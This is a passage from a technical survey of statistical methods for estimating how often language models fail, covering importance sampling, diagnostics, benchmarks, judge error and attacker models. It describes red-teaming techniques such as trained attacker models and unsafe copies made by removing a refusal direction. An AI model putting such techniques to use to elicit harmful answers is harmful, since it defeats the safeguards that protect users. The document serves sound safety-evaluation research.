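Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove that the same thing happens in a textbook setting. They estimate the chance that a standard normal variable lands above γ or below −kγ, using samples from a normal distribution centered on γ. The estimate settles on the probability of the upper tail alone, and the relative error computed from the sample looks small. With γ = 4 and k = 0.9, a sample lands in the lower tail about once in 7 × 10¹³ draws, so nearly every run gives about 3.2 ×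 10⁻⁵, while the true probability is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. Arief and colleagues warn that the cross-entropy method carries the same risk if the family of attackers is too simple or the refits don't converge properly.

They instead estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. They train a classifier that may flag harmless cases but never misses a failure, and estimate the probability that a case is flagged. The guarantee assumes an ordering in which any case more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This assumption can be reasonable for physical systems such as vehicles, but prompts have no obvious ordering of this kind.

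### What the usual diagnostics measure

The most common check on importance weights is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ².

The ESS is n if all n weights are equal, and it is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. In a typical run of the example, the 80 failures all have the same weight, so their ESS is 80, the highest possible value. It drops to 1 only in the rare runs that contain a C failure.

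*Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) points out that effective sample size (ESS) uses only the weights and ignores where the samples lie. So do common related measures based on the entropy of the weights or the largest weight. In *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, Xu (2026) tested a sampler that matched one cluster exactly in a target distribution made up of eight well-separated clusters. Its ESS was about 99% of the number of samples, although it missed 87% of the distribution. Samplers that had learned two of the eight clusters through ordinary training had an ESS of 91–97% while missing 78–87%. ESS is low for a poor sampler that scatters its samples widely, but high for one that fits only part of the distribution very well.

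The sample variance has a similar flaw. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, whatever the two distributions are. They call this absurd, because the sample size actually needed can be arbitrarily large. Their bound on that first sample size is enormous, so the theorem matters more in principle than in practice. In a practical example, they use 100 tosses of a fair coin to represent 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In runs of up to a million samples, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even where the actual error was not.

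Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated runs and accepting the estimate if the average is below a threshold such as 1%. This check detects that small samples are inadequate in the coin example, but not in the three-class example. There, 20,000 prompts yield about 160 equally weighted failures, so the largest share is about 0.6% and the run passes without a single C prompt. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample themselves, in which one rarely sampled point holds half of the probability.

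Another check fits a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, to the largest weights. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) calls this diagnostic local because it can't detect regions that the samples never reached.

An evaluator can also check the average weight of all the prompts, including those that didn't cause a failure. If p is correctly scaled, Xu's results imply that the expected average is below one by the probability that p gives to prompts the attacker can never write. But if the attacker writes C prompts once in a million times, the expected average is one, so the check can't detect the problem. Even if the attacker could never write them, the shortfall would be only 0.0001, which is too small to detect with 10,000 prompts because the standard error is 0.02.

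No diagnostic can entirely rule out missed failures. Xu proves that for any method that examines finitely many points, there are two distributions that look the same at all of those points but differ almost completely in how much the sampler misses. Similarly, a language model that has answered a million prompts safely may still fail on one that nobody has tried.

### Adding prompts from p

Drawing a share α of the prompts from p caps every weight at 1/α. With α = 0.1 in the example, the probability of a C prompt rises from 10⁻⁶ to 1.09 × 10⁻⁵, and its weight falls from 100 to 9.2. The variance falls by a factor of 11.

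But 10,000 prompts still contain only about 0.1 C prompts on average. About 95% of runs have no C failure and still give an estimate of 10⁻⁵. The safeguard works by including a small plain sample, here 1,000 prompts from p, which finds rare failures no faster than plain sampling does. To have a 95% chance of seeing one C failure, the evaluator would need about 550,000 prompts in total.

If none of the 1,000 prompts in the plain sample from p fails, the rule of three gives a valid upper bound of μ < 0.3% at 95% confidence. The bound is 50 times the true value, but it doesn't depend on what the attacker covers.

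The cap of 1/α also requires choosing between p and the attacker once per prompt. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models' probabilities at every token, so the cap applies to each token and the caps multiply. With equal shares, a 60-token text could have a weight of up to 2⁶⁰, about 10¹⁸. If the original model takes over after ten tokens, which is another of their options, the cap is 2¹⁰, about 1,000.

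### How many samples a mismatch requires

Chatterjee and Diaconis also derive how many samples are needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. The answer is roughly exp(KL(p_S‖q)), which depends on the forward divergence. If the evaluator draws eᵗ times that many, the average relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln(p_S(x)/q(x)) > KL(p_S‖q) + t/2),

where x is a failing prompt drawn from p_S. If the evaluator draws eᵗ times fewer, a similar bound shows that the estimate will probably fall far short of μ.

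Both bounds are informative only if ln(p_S(x)/q(x)) stays close to its average, so that deviations of t/2 are unlikely. This is plausible for long texts, because the logarithm is a sum over tokens. If the tokens contribute fairly independently, the average grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the spread grows only in proportion to the square root of the length.

The three-class attacker violates this condition because the weights of its failing prompts take only two values, which are very different. Its forward divergence is 12.4 nats, which suggests a sample size of about 250,000 prompts, but 88% of runs of that size contain no C failure.

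Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give an exact condition that covers such cases. They prove that, over a sequence of increasingly difficult problems, μ̂/μ converges to 1 if and only if w(x)/(nμ) converges to zero for failing prompts x drawn from p_S. In plain sampling every weight is 1, so this is the familiar condition that the expected number of failures, nμ, must be large. In the example, five sixths of the failures users encounter belong to class C and have a weight of 100, so n must be much larger than 100/(6 × 10⁻⁵), or about 1.7 million.

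Beh and colleagues also show that the attack success rate is at least exp(−KL(p_S‖q)), so an attacker that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has a forward divergence of at least 9.2 nats. A high success rate doesn't imply a low divergence, as the example of the attacker that found only insults showed.

Evaluators more often choose a sample size from the variance, which can lead them to draw far more samples than necessary. In the coin example, the divergence is 8.2 nats, which corresponds to about 3,700 samples, while the sample size based on the variance is 2.8 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap has no limit, and that the variance can be infinite when the divergence is finite. The divergence describes accuracy in typical runs, but a few extremely large weights can dominate the variance even when they are too rare to affect a typical run.

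### Longer prompts and conversations

The divergence between two language models is a sum over tokens, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with prompt length. A mismatch of 0.2 nats per token means the attacker gives each token of a typical failing prompt about 82% of its probability under p_S. Over 60 tokens this adds up to 12 nats, which requires about 160,000 samples.

| Tokens written by the attacker | 0.05 nats per token | 0.1 nats per token | 0.2 nats per token |
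|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 7 | 55 |
| 60 | 20 | 400 | 160,000 |
| 100 | 150 | 22,000 | 490 million |
| 300 | 3.3 million | 10¹³ | 10²⁶ |

These numbers are thresholds, and a precise estimate needs more prompts. A run with far fewer prompts than the threshold will usually underestimate μ. For example, if the log-weights are normally distributed, every attack prompt succeeds, and the mismatch is 12 nats, a typical run of 1,000 prompts gives an estimate below a tenth of μ.

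The last row corresponds to a conversation with five user turns of 60 tokens each. The target's replies add nothing to the mismatch because their probabilities cancel in the weights. To keep the requirement at 160,000, the attacker would still have to stay within 0.04 nats per token over the entire conversation, which is hard for a model trained to write attacks.

Evaluators can lower the requirement by giving the attacker less to write. If the attacker writes only the first ten tokens and p completes the prompt, the probabilities of the later tokens cancel in the weight. In a conversation, the attacker might write one turn and leave the rest to the simulated user that defines p. The success rate will probably fall, since the completion may omit what would have caused the failure. An attacker that fills a few slots in a template has few choices to get wrong, which helps explain why importance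 sampling is easier with templates.

### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues use effective sample size in a more modest role, to steer training. Iterative Unalignment, published in September 2026, is the gradient-based method that they settled on after trying the cross-entropy update. It trains a copy of the target to produce a rare event and then reweights the copy's responses. At each of 300 training steps, the copy writes 128 responses y and takes a gradient step to increase the average of

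S(y) − λ Σ KL(q(· | y_<t)‖p(· | y_<t)).

Here q is the copy and p is the original. S is a score that should rise as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a certain token appears, S is the average log-probability the copy assigns to that token across all positions. The penalty compares the two models' full next-token distributions at every position, so it provides feedback even when no response contains the event.

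After each step, the method updates the strength of the penalty:

λ ← λ exp(η(ρ − ESS/m)),

where m is the number of responses being compared, ρ is a target value and η controls the speed of adjustment. If the weights become too uneven, λ rises and holds the copy closer to the original. Until a tenth of the responses contain the event, the rule uses all the responses and aims for a ratio of 0.5%. After that, it uses only responses with the event and aims for 10%.

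Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot verify coverage of responses that never appeared. If the copy has narrowed to one kind of event and all the observed weights are equal, the ratio is 100%, and the rule wrongly loosens the penalty.

The method nevertheless did very well on simple events. GPT-2 Small continued the phrase "Once upon a time", and the event was that a chosen token appeared in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. To get reliable reference values, Yang and colleagues summed the probability the model gave the token at each position before its first appearance. Every ordinary response then contributes to the reference value, even if it doesn't contain the token. About a million responses were enough to measure probabilities near 10⁻⁹ to within about 1%.

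For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, Iterative Unalignment took over 800 times less computing time than plain sampling on average, including the time to train the copy. This held at all three response lengths and at every accuracy level. With 50-token responses, getting within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs took about 37 minutes of GPU time, compared with an estimated 25 days for plain sampling.

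The conditions were favorable, with small models, short responses, and a score that matched the event almost perfectly. When the event required three particular words in any order, the largest saving was 11-fold. For the most common event of this type, with a probability of 0.66%, the method took about 150 times longer than plain sampling because of the training time. The single-token estimates needed about four times as many samples on Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion parameters, as on GPT-2 Small.

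For one token with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, but by mean squared relative error this was the method's greatest improvement over plain sampling. An estimate that is far too low has a squared relative error of at most 1, while one that is 100 times too high has an error of 9,801. Yang and colleagues therefore judge accuracy by the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)|, which gives equal weight to estimates ten times too low and ten times too high. The result still depends on the tolerance. The three-class estimate is too low by a factor of six in 99.5% of runs, and it would meet their factor-of-ten standard.

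Iterative Unalignment samples responses to one fixed prompt, so it estimates f(x) rather than μ. An evaluator could use it to measure f(x) for many prompts drawn from p and average the results. But training a separate copy for each prompt took 213 seconds even for ten-token responses from GPT-2 Small.

Much of the method would also work for an attacker that writes prompts. The attacker could start as a copy of a model fitted to user prompts, with the same token-by-token penalty and the same adjustments to λ. The score is harder to transfer, because whether a prompt causes a failure depends on how another model responds to it. The evaluator would need a differentiable predictor of failure, which might miss some kinds of failure. Yang and colleagues consider this error worse than a score that is also high for harmless cases. Such a score wastes samples, but the penalty can't recover failures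 that the score misses.

### Practical checks

Evaluators can't find what an attacker misses from its own prompts, so they need failures from other sources. The most direct check is to train several attackers independently and compute the weight of each one's failing prompts under the others. A failing prompt with weight w would add w/n to the estimate if the attacker had written it. If w is much larger than nμ̂, a single such prompt would make the estimate many times larger, so the attacker has undersampled it. In the three-class example, nμ̂ is 10,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.1. If a second attacker finds one C failure, that failure's weight under the first attacker is 100, a thousand times nμ̂. This check requires no new queries to the target and works equally well with failures from user complaints or human red-teamers. The evaluator can then draw from a mixture of the attackers and compute all the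 weights under the mixture.

Independent attackers can miss the same failures, especially if they start from the same model. *Yes, but Did It Work?* recommends widely spread starting points for the analogous problem in statistics. For attackers, this could mean using different base models, instructions and languages.

Overlap between searches can also help show whether failures have been missed. Xu ran many searches from random starting points and distrusted the result if quadrupling their number turned up noticeably more clusters, or if much of the probability lay in clusters that only one search had found. Of 60 set-ups, 16 passed this test, and the answers for 15 of those were accurate to within 0.01. In one case where the test failed, the smaller and larger sets of searches had found the same four of eight clusters. By analogy, if there are many kinds of failure that only one of ten attackers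 found, there are probably others that none of them found. But agreement among the ten doesn't prove that nothing is missing.

Planted failures test the whole procedure against a known answer. The evaluator adds an artificial rule, such as counting any Portuguese prompt about beekeeping as a failure, and doesn't tell the people who train the attacker. The evaluator can easily measure the rule's frequency under p without querying the target. If 100 of ten million logged prompts match the rule, the planted failure has a probability of 10⁻⁵, with an error of about 10%. The evaluator then checks whether the estimate includes this amount. If the evaluator plants 20 failures and the attackers find them all, they probably miss less than 14% of failures of that type (at 95% confidence). This limit doesn't apply to real failures, which may be much harder to find.

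Plain sampling is the strongest check where it is practical. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary responses per request. A sample of that size can't verify probabilities much below 10⁻⁴ because it would contain too few failures.

Detecting an error takes fewer prompts than estimating μ precisely. In the three-class example, a plain sample of 60,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing a C failure, and the weight of that one prompt is enough to expose the error. Estimating μ to within 10% by plain sampling would take 1.7 million prompts. If 60,000 prompts are too few for the failure being studied, the evaluator can run the comparison on an easier problem, such as an earlier version of the target or a stricter judge that flags more responses. Agreement on the easier problem is encouraging, but the attacker may still miss whatever causes the rarer failures.

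## Tests of accuracy against known probabilities

Several research groups have compared estimates of rare failure probabilities with values known from much larger plain samples. They had to choose how to score an estimate of a tiny probability, and that choice can change which method scores best.

### Scoring an estimate

The usual score, the squared error (μ̂ − μ)², gives very little weight to errors on rare events. If μ is 10⁻⁹ and the estimate is 10⁻⁶, the squared error is about 10⁻¹², the same as when μ is 10⁻⁵ and the estimate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. An error of a factor of 1,000 therefore counts the same as an error of 10%. Dividing by μ² makes the error relative to the true value, but an estimate of zero then scores the same as an estimate of twice the true value.

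Wu and Hilton instead used a loss based on the Itakura–Saito divergence:

loss = μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability μ, so a tenfold error in a given direction gives the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is also a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than their honest expectation of μ. Someone who thinks μ is equally likely to be 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁶ does best to report the average, about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Under the squared error of the logarithm, which lacks this property, the same person does best to report 10⁻⁷, about a fifth of that average.

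An estimate of exactly zero makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite, and an importance sampler returns zero whenever it finds no failures. Wu and Hilton got around this by fitting the estimates to known probabilities before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu object that this changes the estimates using information that nobody would have in practice. Their own score, the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, leaves the estimates alone:

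loss = μ^(a−2) ∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−a) dt, with t running from μ to μ̂.

The integral adds up a penalty for every value t between the truth and the estimate. The penalty grows with the distance from the truth, and the factor (t + ε)^(−a) makes it larger for small t. A larger exponent a therefore penalizes underestimates more heavily relative to overestimates. The factor in front of the integral keeps the penalty for a given relative error about the same however rare the event is. With ε = 0, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss at a = 2 and half the squared relative error at a = 0.

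The table gives the penalty for a tenfold error in each direction, with ε = 0, and the uses that Parulekar and Liu suggest for values of a in that range.

| a | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 40.5 | None |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | Comparing methods |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 | Product safety |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.41 | Audits for catastrophic risk |
| 4 | 284 | 0.16 | Audits for catastrophic risk |

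The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. A zero estimate then has about the same loss as an estimate of ε would have without the shift. Parulekar and Liu set ε to 3.5 × 10⁻¹² for a = 1.5, so a zero estimate for an event with probability 10⁻⁹ has the same loss as an underestimate by a factor of about 300. An optional factor gives more weight to the rarest events.

### How the ranking changes with the price

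Parulekar and Liu used this loss to rescore the methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, and added a method of their own, GA-AMLS. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, then estimates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the rare token wins. It approaches this region in steps:

1. Start with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs.
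2. Keep the 40% that come closest to producing the token, and set the threshold at the weakest of these.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again, and move the copies around with a random walk that never falls below the threshold.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until the token wins.

Each step multiplies the estimate by about 0.4, so estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 steps. Unlike importance sampling, the method does not require knowing the probability of an input.

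These are the average losses over the eight input distributions:

| Model | a | QLD | GA-AMLS | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 67 | 17 | 225 | 456 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 54 | 51 | 443 | 453 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 47 | 28 | 707 | 380 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 7.9 | 670 | 84,000 | 312,000 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 2,017 | 20,500 | 338,000 | 285,000 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 857 | 4,547 | 538,000 | 279,000 |

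When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS scores better than QLD on two of the models and about the same on the third. At a = 2, QLD scores better on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, which is penalized only lightly at a = 2. GA-AMLS is less biased, but some of its estimates are far too low. At a = 2, an estimate 1,000 times too low receives a penalty of 992, so a few such tokens can determine the average. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer QLD's overestimates, but someone deciding which of fifty failures to fix first probably wouldn't.

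None of these methods is very accurate. An average loss of 17 at a = 1.5 is equivalent to every estimate being off by a factor of about 110, although a few very bad estimates probably account for much of the loss.

The importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, come last in every row because they often return zero. Wu and Hilton ranked them first, but only after their fit had replaced the zeros. The two rankings aren't exactly comparable, because Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in QLD that had made it look worse. The new ranking is closer to what an evaluator would see in practice, but the size of the samplers' losses means little because it depends on ε. At a = 2, one zero for a token with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ adds about 15,000 to a model's average, and a larger ε would make it add much less. The order of QLD and GA-AMLS hardly changed when Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders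 of magnitude.

The reference values matter more, because for the rarest tokens they rest on only a handful of occurrences. When Parulekar and Liu dropped tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD at a = 1.5. GA-AMLS also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tails. In a check on twelve tokens with random hexadecimal inputs, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low when a normal distribution was assumed, and none were too low by that much with the heaviest-tailed alternative. GA-AMLS may also count some activations that no possible prompt could produce.

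### Steered copies of chat models

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on five chat models, estimating how often each one answers a given request harmfully. They made unsafe copies of the target model by finding a direction in its activations associated with refusing and partly removing it. Removing more of it produces more harmful answers but also moves the copy further from the target, which makes the importance weights more uneven. The other two settings are the share of the target's probabilities mixed back in at each token and when the target takes over.

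To choose the three settings, the researchers generated responses to a tenth of the requests using randomly chosen settings, then applied the cross-entropy objective to the harmful responses. Evaluating another combination of settings requires only rescoring the same responses. They then used the chosen settings for all requests to that model.

With 1,000 responses per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from plain samples of 10,000. The 10- to 20-fold reduction in the number of responses needed applies to harmful requests and to sycophancy and made-up facts in answers to harmless but leading questions. The method helped more with sycophancy than with made-up facts, which were more common.

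Angell and colleagues say that 500 responses are enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴, but their reference values can only roughly confirm this. At a true probability of 10⁻⁴, a plain sample of 10,000 contains one harmful response on average, and 37% of such samples contain none. The comparison leaves out requests with a reference value of zero, so the reference values for the remaining requests with this true probability would average 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, about 60% too high. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 only show that the probability lies between about 0.0005 and 0.0018. The agreement between the estimates and the reference values is therefore good evidence of accuracy for probabilities of 10⁻³ and above, and rough evidence near 10⁻⁴. Some of the published estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4, are too small to check with a plain sample of any practical size.

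Rewording a request can change the estimate substantially. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. For one paraphrase of the same Phi-4 request, the estimate was 1.5 × 10⁻³. Plain sampling confirmed that wording has a real effect. With 100 responses to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests in a subset of 100, and to 61% of their worst paraphrases. An accurate f(x) for one wording is therefore a poor guide to μ, which averages over the wordings users choose.

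### PosteriorBench

The most thorough test so far is PosteriorBench. Xun and colleagues took 20 short user messages from WildChat and had Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small chat model, answer each one 50 million times in at most 50 tokens. They then used simple text rules to label the billion responses for seven behaviors, such as swearing, switching to Chinese characters or mentioning goblins. They chose 21 pairs of message and behavior as tasks, each with at least 500 examples, with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. The reference probabilities have standard errors below 5%.

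In each task, a method builds a sampler that produces the behavior in at least 10% of its responses. Xun and colleagues then measure the forward and reverse divergence between the sampler's examples and real ones. They measure compute by the number of inferences, where generating a response or computing its probability is one inference.

Some of the methods they compared only write a system prompt or add a steering vector. These methods take little compute, but they stopped improving after about 100,000 inferences, even when the system prompt search covered up to 131,072 candidates. One task, a book review that contains a dash, suggests why. The prompt with the highest success rate told the model to use dashes as section markers. It worked 99% of the time, but real examples have dashes in ordinary sentences, and the forward divergence was 23 nats. EB-JC chose a prompt that asked for dashes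 within the prose, which lowered the forward divergence to 11 nats but had a success rate of 17%. Searching more prompts finds better instructions, but an instruction to show a behavior still changes much more about a response than the behavior itself. Mixing the original model's probabilities back into the samplers lowered both divergences, which fits this explanation.

Fine-tuning on real examples kept improving with more inferences and overtook the prompts at about a million. On the review task it came within 0.4 nats of the target distribution. The examples must first be found by plain sampling, and Xun and colleagues include those inferences in the total. Five training methods from earlier work are designed to avoid this step by learning from examples that the partly trained sampler produces. One of them, GDC, is essentially the cross-entropy update applied to responses. None clearly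 beat ordinary fine-tuning for the same number of inferences, and on the rarest tasks they often produced too few examples to learn from. Xun and colleagues conclude that no method was both efficient and faithful. Prompts and steering also had high divergences on two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

Xun and colleagues also used each sampler to estimate the probability of its target behavior from 960 responses. The best prompt-based methods were typically off by 3 to 4.5 nats, or a factor of 20 to 90. Fine-tuning at the largest budget, about four million inferences, was off by a factor of four. Among the 4,968 samplers that met the 10% requirement, the error had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the forward divergence and 0.85 with the reverse divergence.

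The results also support Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule for how many samples a mismatch requires. Applied to a sampler's successes, the rule gives a requirement of about exp(KL(p_S‖q_S))/q(S) responses. Samplers that needed fewer than the available 960 had a median error of 7%. The others mostly underestimated the probability, and their underestimates were worse when they needed more responses. For the swear-word task described earlier, the system prompt chosen by EB-JC would need at least 280 billion responses. A fixed instruction to swear produced responses closer to real examples but would still need at least 70 million, while plain sampling would get within 10% after about two million.

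Fine-tuning doesn't solve this if the aim is only to estimate the probability. At four million inferences, plain sampling had produced 1,221 real training examples for the median task. Counting them gives the probability to within about 3%, while the estimate from the sampler trained on them is off by a factor of four. The trained sampler can produce more examples to study, but it would save work on the estimate only if its training examples took less compute to find than they do with plain sampling.

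### When the judge is wrong

PosteriorBench avoids most judge error by defining its main behaviors with text rules. Angell and colleagues needed a model as judge and used the same one for the estimates and the reference values, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the judge was right.

Suppose the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶ and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. A plain sample then gives a rate of about 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, and 99% of the flagged responses are harmless. The standard correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, is

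corrected rate = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR),

with TPR and FPR as defined earlier. The formula is exact if both are known. Here, however, it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and getting within 10% of the truth requires knowing the FPR to within 10⁻⁷. That would take about ten billion harmless responses with reliable labels. With 10,000 labels, the evaluator has a 37% chance of seeing no false flags, in which case the corrected rate is still 100 times too high. With two false flags, it is negative. This happens in practice: in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a correction that relied on three labels pushed three of four rates below zero.

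Reweighting can greatly reduce the error from the judge's false flags. Suppose all the failures come from one odd kind of prompt, which makes up two in a million user prompts and fails half of the time. An attacker writes only this kind, with the same relative frequencies as users, so every prompt has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Of 1,000 prompts, about 500 cause failures, and the rest produce an average of 0.05 false flags in total. The estimate is 10⁻⁶, which is correct. Poor coverage helps here because the attacker never writes ordinary prompts, and false flags on those would make up 99% of everything the judge flagged across user prompts.

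Drawing a tenth of the prompts from p, the standard safeguard for coverage, reintroduces the error. A sample of 100,000 prompts then includes 10,000 ordinary ones, and the judge wrongly flags about one of them. Its weight is 10, so it adds 10/100,000 = 10⁻⁴ to the estimate. But a person can find this mistake by reading a single response, whereas a plain sample large enough to contain 100 true failures would give them about 10,000 false flags to read.

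Reweighting doesn't correct the judge's systematic errors on prompts that users really send. Suppose the judge always flags the answers to one harmless question as failures, and this question makes up one in 10,000 user prompts, a hundred times as many as all the true failures together. An attacker trained on the judge's verdicts can't distinguish these false positives from true failures, so if it matched the distribution of flagged prompts perfectly, it would produce the harmless question 99% of the time. The importance weights and the estimated flag rate would both be correct, but that rate would be about 100 times the true failure probability.

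People can correct the estimate for false positives by reviewing a sample of flagged responses, drawn in proportion to their importance weights, and multiplying the estimate by the share they confirm as failures. If they confirm only 1%, they have to review about 10,000 responses to find 100 real failures, so it is usually easier to fix the judge's instructions and rerun the judge on the saved responses.

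Reviewing flagged responses can't reveal failures that the judge missed. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a set of customer transactions handled by AI agents, and it flagged nothing at all in one part of the data. No correction or reweighting can recover a failure rate when there are no flags. Evaluators therefore have to check some unflagged responses too, and their choice of responses affects the error rates they measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that if a labeler does worse on the high-risk items that a sampling method favors, error rates measured on a convenient validation set will be wrong. Attack prompts are often strange, so a judge tested on ordinary conversations may miss more failures among them. Error rates measured on one target also may not hold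 for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing them requires assuming that the judge behaves the same way for both.

A second judge can reduce false flags. For two behaviors that text rules couldn't capture, Xun and colleagues counted a response only if two different models agreed that it showed the behavior. If the second judge wrongly confirms 1% of the first one's false flags, the false-flag rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million. That would still double the estimate for a failure with a true probability of one in a million. Two language models may well also make the same mistakes.

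### Prompts or responses

Some of these tests draw prompts at random and estimate μ for a specified p, while others fix the prompt and estimate f(x).

| Test | What varies | Source of the reference values | Smallest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu | Prompts made of independent random tokens | Four billion random inputs | 10⁻⁹ |
| Kim and colleagues | Values in math templates | Every variant of each template | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
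| Angell and colleagues | Responses | 10,000 responses per request | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Xun and colleagues | Responses | 50 million responses per message | 10⁻⁵ |
| Yang and colleagues | Responses | Token probabilities summed over plain samples | About 10⁻¹⁰ |

Eshra and colleagues also vary prompts, but draw them from a surrogate model's embeddings rather than from what users write. Liu and colleagues work on responses, as does *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, which includes a useful check for when the true rate is unknown. The paper strengthens a failure in a fine-tuned model, then estimates the original rate from the same batch in two ways. One method extrapolates the logarithm of the failure rate linearly back to the original model, and the other reweights the failures. Because the methods rest on different assumptions, a large gap between their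 estimates warns that at least one may be wrong.

A limited search found no test, against a known failure rate, of the method this approach is meant to support. In that method, an attacker language model writes natural prompts and an evaluator reweights them to match a distribution of users. Xun and colleagues say their framework could include a simulated user, but they test only fixed messages. Angell and colleagues say that modeling the ordinary prompts users send would be an extremely valuable extension.

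Such a test looks feasible. For a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁴, a million prompts drawn from a fitted model of users would contain about 100 failures, enough for a reference value with an error of 10%. Xun and colleagues generated a thousand times as many responses. Until someone runs the test, their results on responses are probably the best guide, since a language model produces both prompts and responses one token at a time. Prompts could be harder, because the attacker has to predict how another model will respond.

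## Attackers whose probabilities cannot be computed

To compute the weight p(x)/q(x), the evaluator needs q(x), the exact probability that the attacker writes prompt x. Many red-teaming methods don't provide it, because the attacker reasons before it writes, runs behind a commercial interface, evolves a pool of prompts by trial and error, or is a person. How much of importance sampling the evaluator can still use depends on what they know about q.

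| What the evaluator knows about q | Typical attacker | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of every prompt | One language model, or a mixture of a few | Unbiased estimates and lower bounds |
| The probability up to a constant | A random walk through prompts | A ratio estimate with a small bias |
| The probability of a prompt together with its hidden steps | A model that reasons or revises first | Unbiased estimates with extra variance |
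| A bound on each probability | A diffusion language model | An estimate that errs in a known direction |
| Nothing | A closed model, an evolutionary search, a person | Learned weights, or a very weak lower bound |

### A missing constant

Random walks such as Wu and Hilton's MHIS draw from q(x) = q̃(x)/Z, where q̃(x) is easy to compute and the constant Z is not. The self-normalized estimator cancels Z, but only works if the walk also visits ordinary prompts that never fail. A language model g, fine-tuned on part of the walk's output, removes this requirement. Because the probabilities under g add up to one, averaging over the rest of the walk gives

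E[g(x)/q̃(x)] = Σ (q̃(x)/Z) (g(x)/q̃(x)) = 1/Z.

The average of y p(x)/q̃(x) is μ/Z, so dividing it by the average above gives μ. The walk now only has to cover the failing prompts and the prompts that g generates. The self-normalized estimator is the special case g = p. The result is still a ratio, so it has a small bias. Stopping the walk before it reaches q adds another error, which no choice of g corrects.

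### Private reasoning and revisions

Suppose the attacker writes some private reasoning h and then the prompt x. The probability of the pair, q(h, x), is a product over tokens and easy to compute. But the probability of the prompt alone is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it:

q(x) = Σ_h q(h, x).

*Recursive Monte Carlo and Variational Inference with Auxiliary Variables* (2022) gives a way around the sum. The evaluator chooses a second distribution, r(h | x), that guesses the hidden steps from the finished prompt, and uses the weight

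w = p(x) r(h | x)/q(h, x).

Averaging over the attacker's pairs gives

E[yw] = Σ_x Σ_h q(h, x) f(x) p(x) r(h | x)/q(h, x)

= Σ_x p(x) f(x) Σ_h r(h | x) = μ.

The last step requires only that the probabilities r(h | x) add up to one for each prompt. The support condition is that q(h, x) is positive wherever p(x)f(x)r(h | x) is. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) uses weights of this kind with language models. It also covers the case where r has hidden steps of its own, which requires a third distribution from which to sample guesses for those steps.

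This method adds variance to the estimate. Since q(h, x) = q(x)q(h | x), the weight equals the correct weight, p(x)/q(x), times a random factor, r(h | x)/q(h | x), that averages to one. This factor always equals one if r matches the attacker's true distribution of hidden steps given x, and it varies more the worse the match is.

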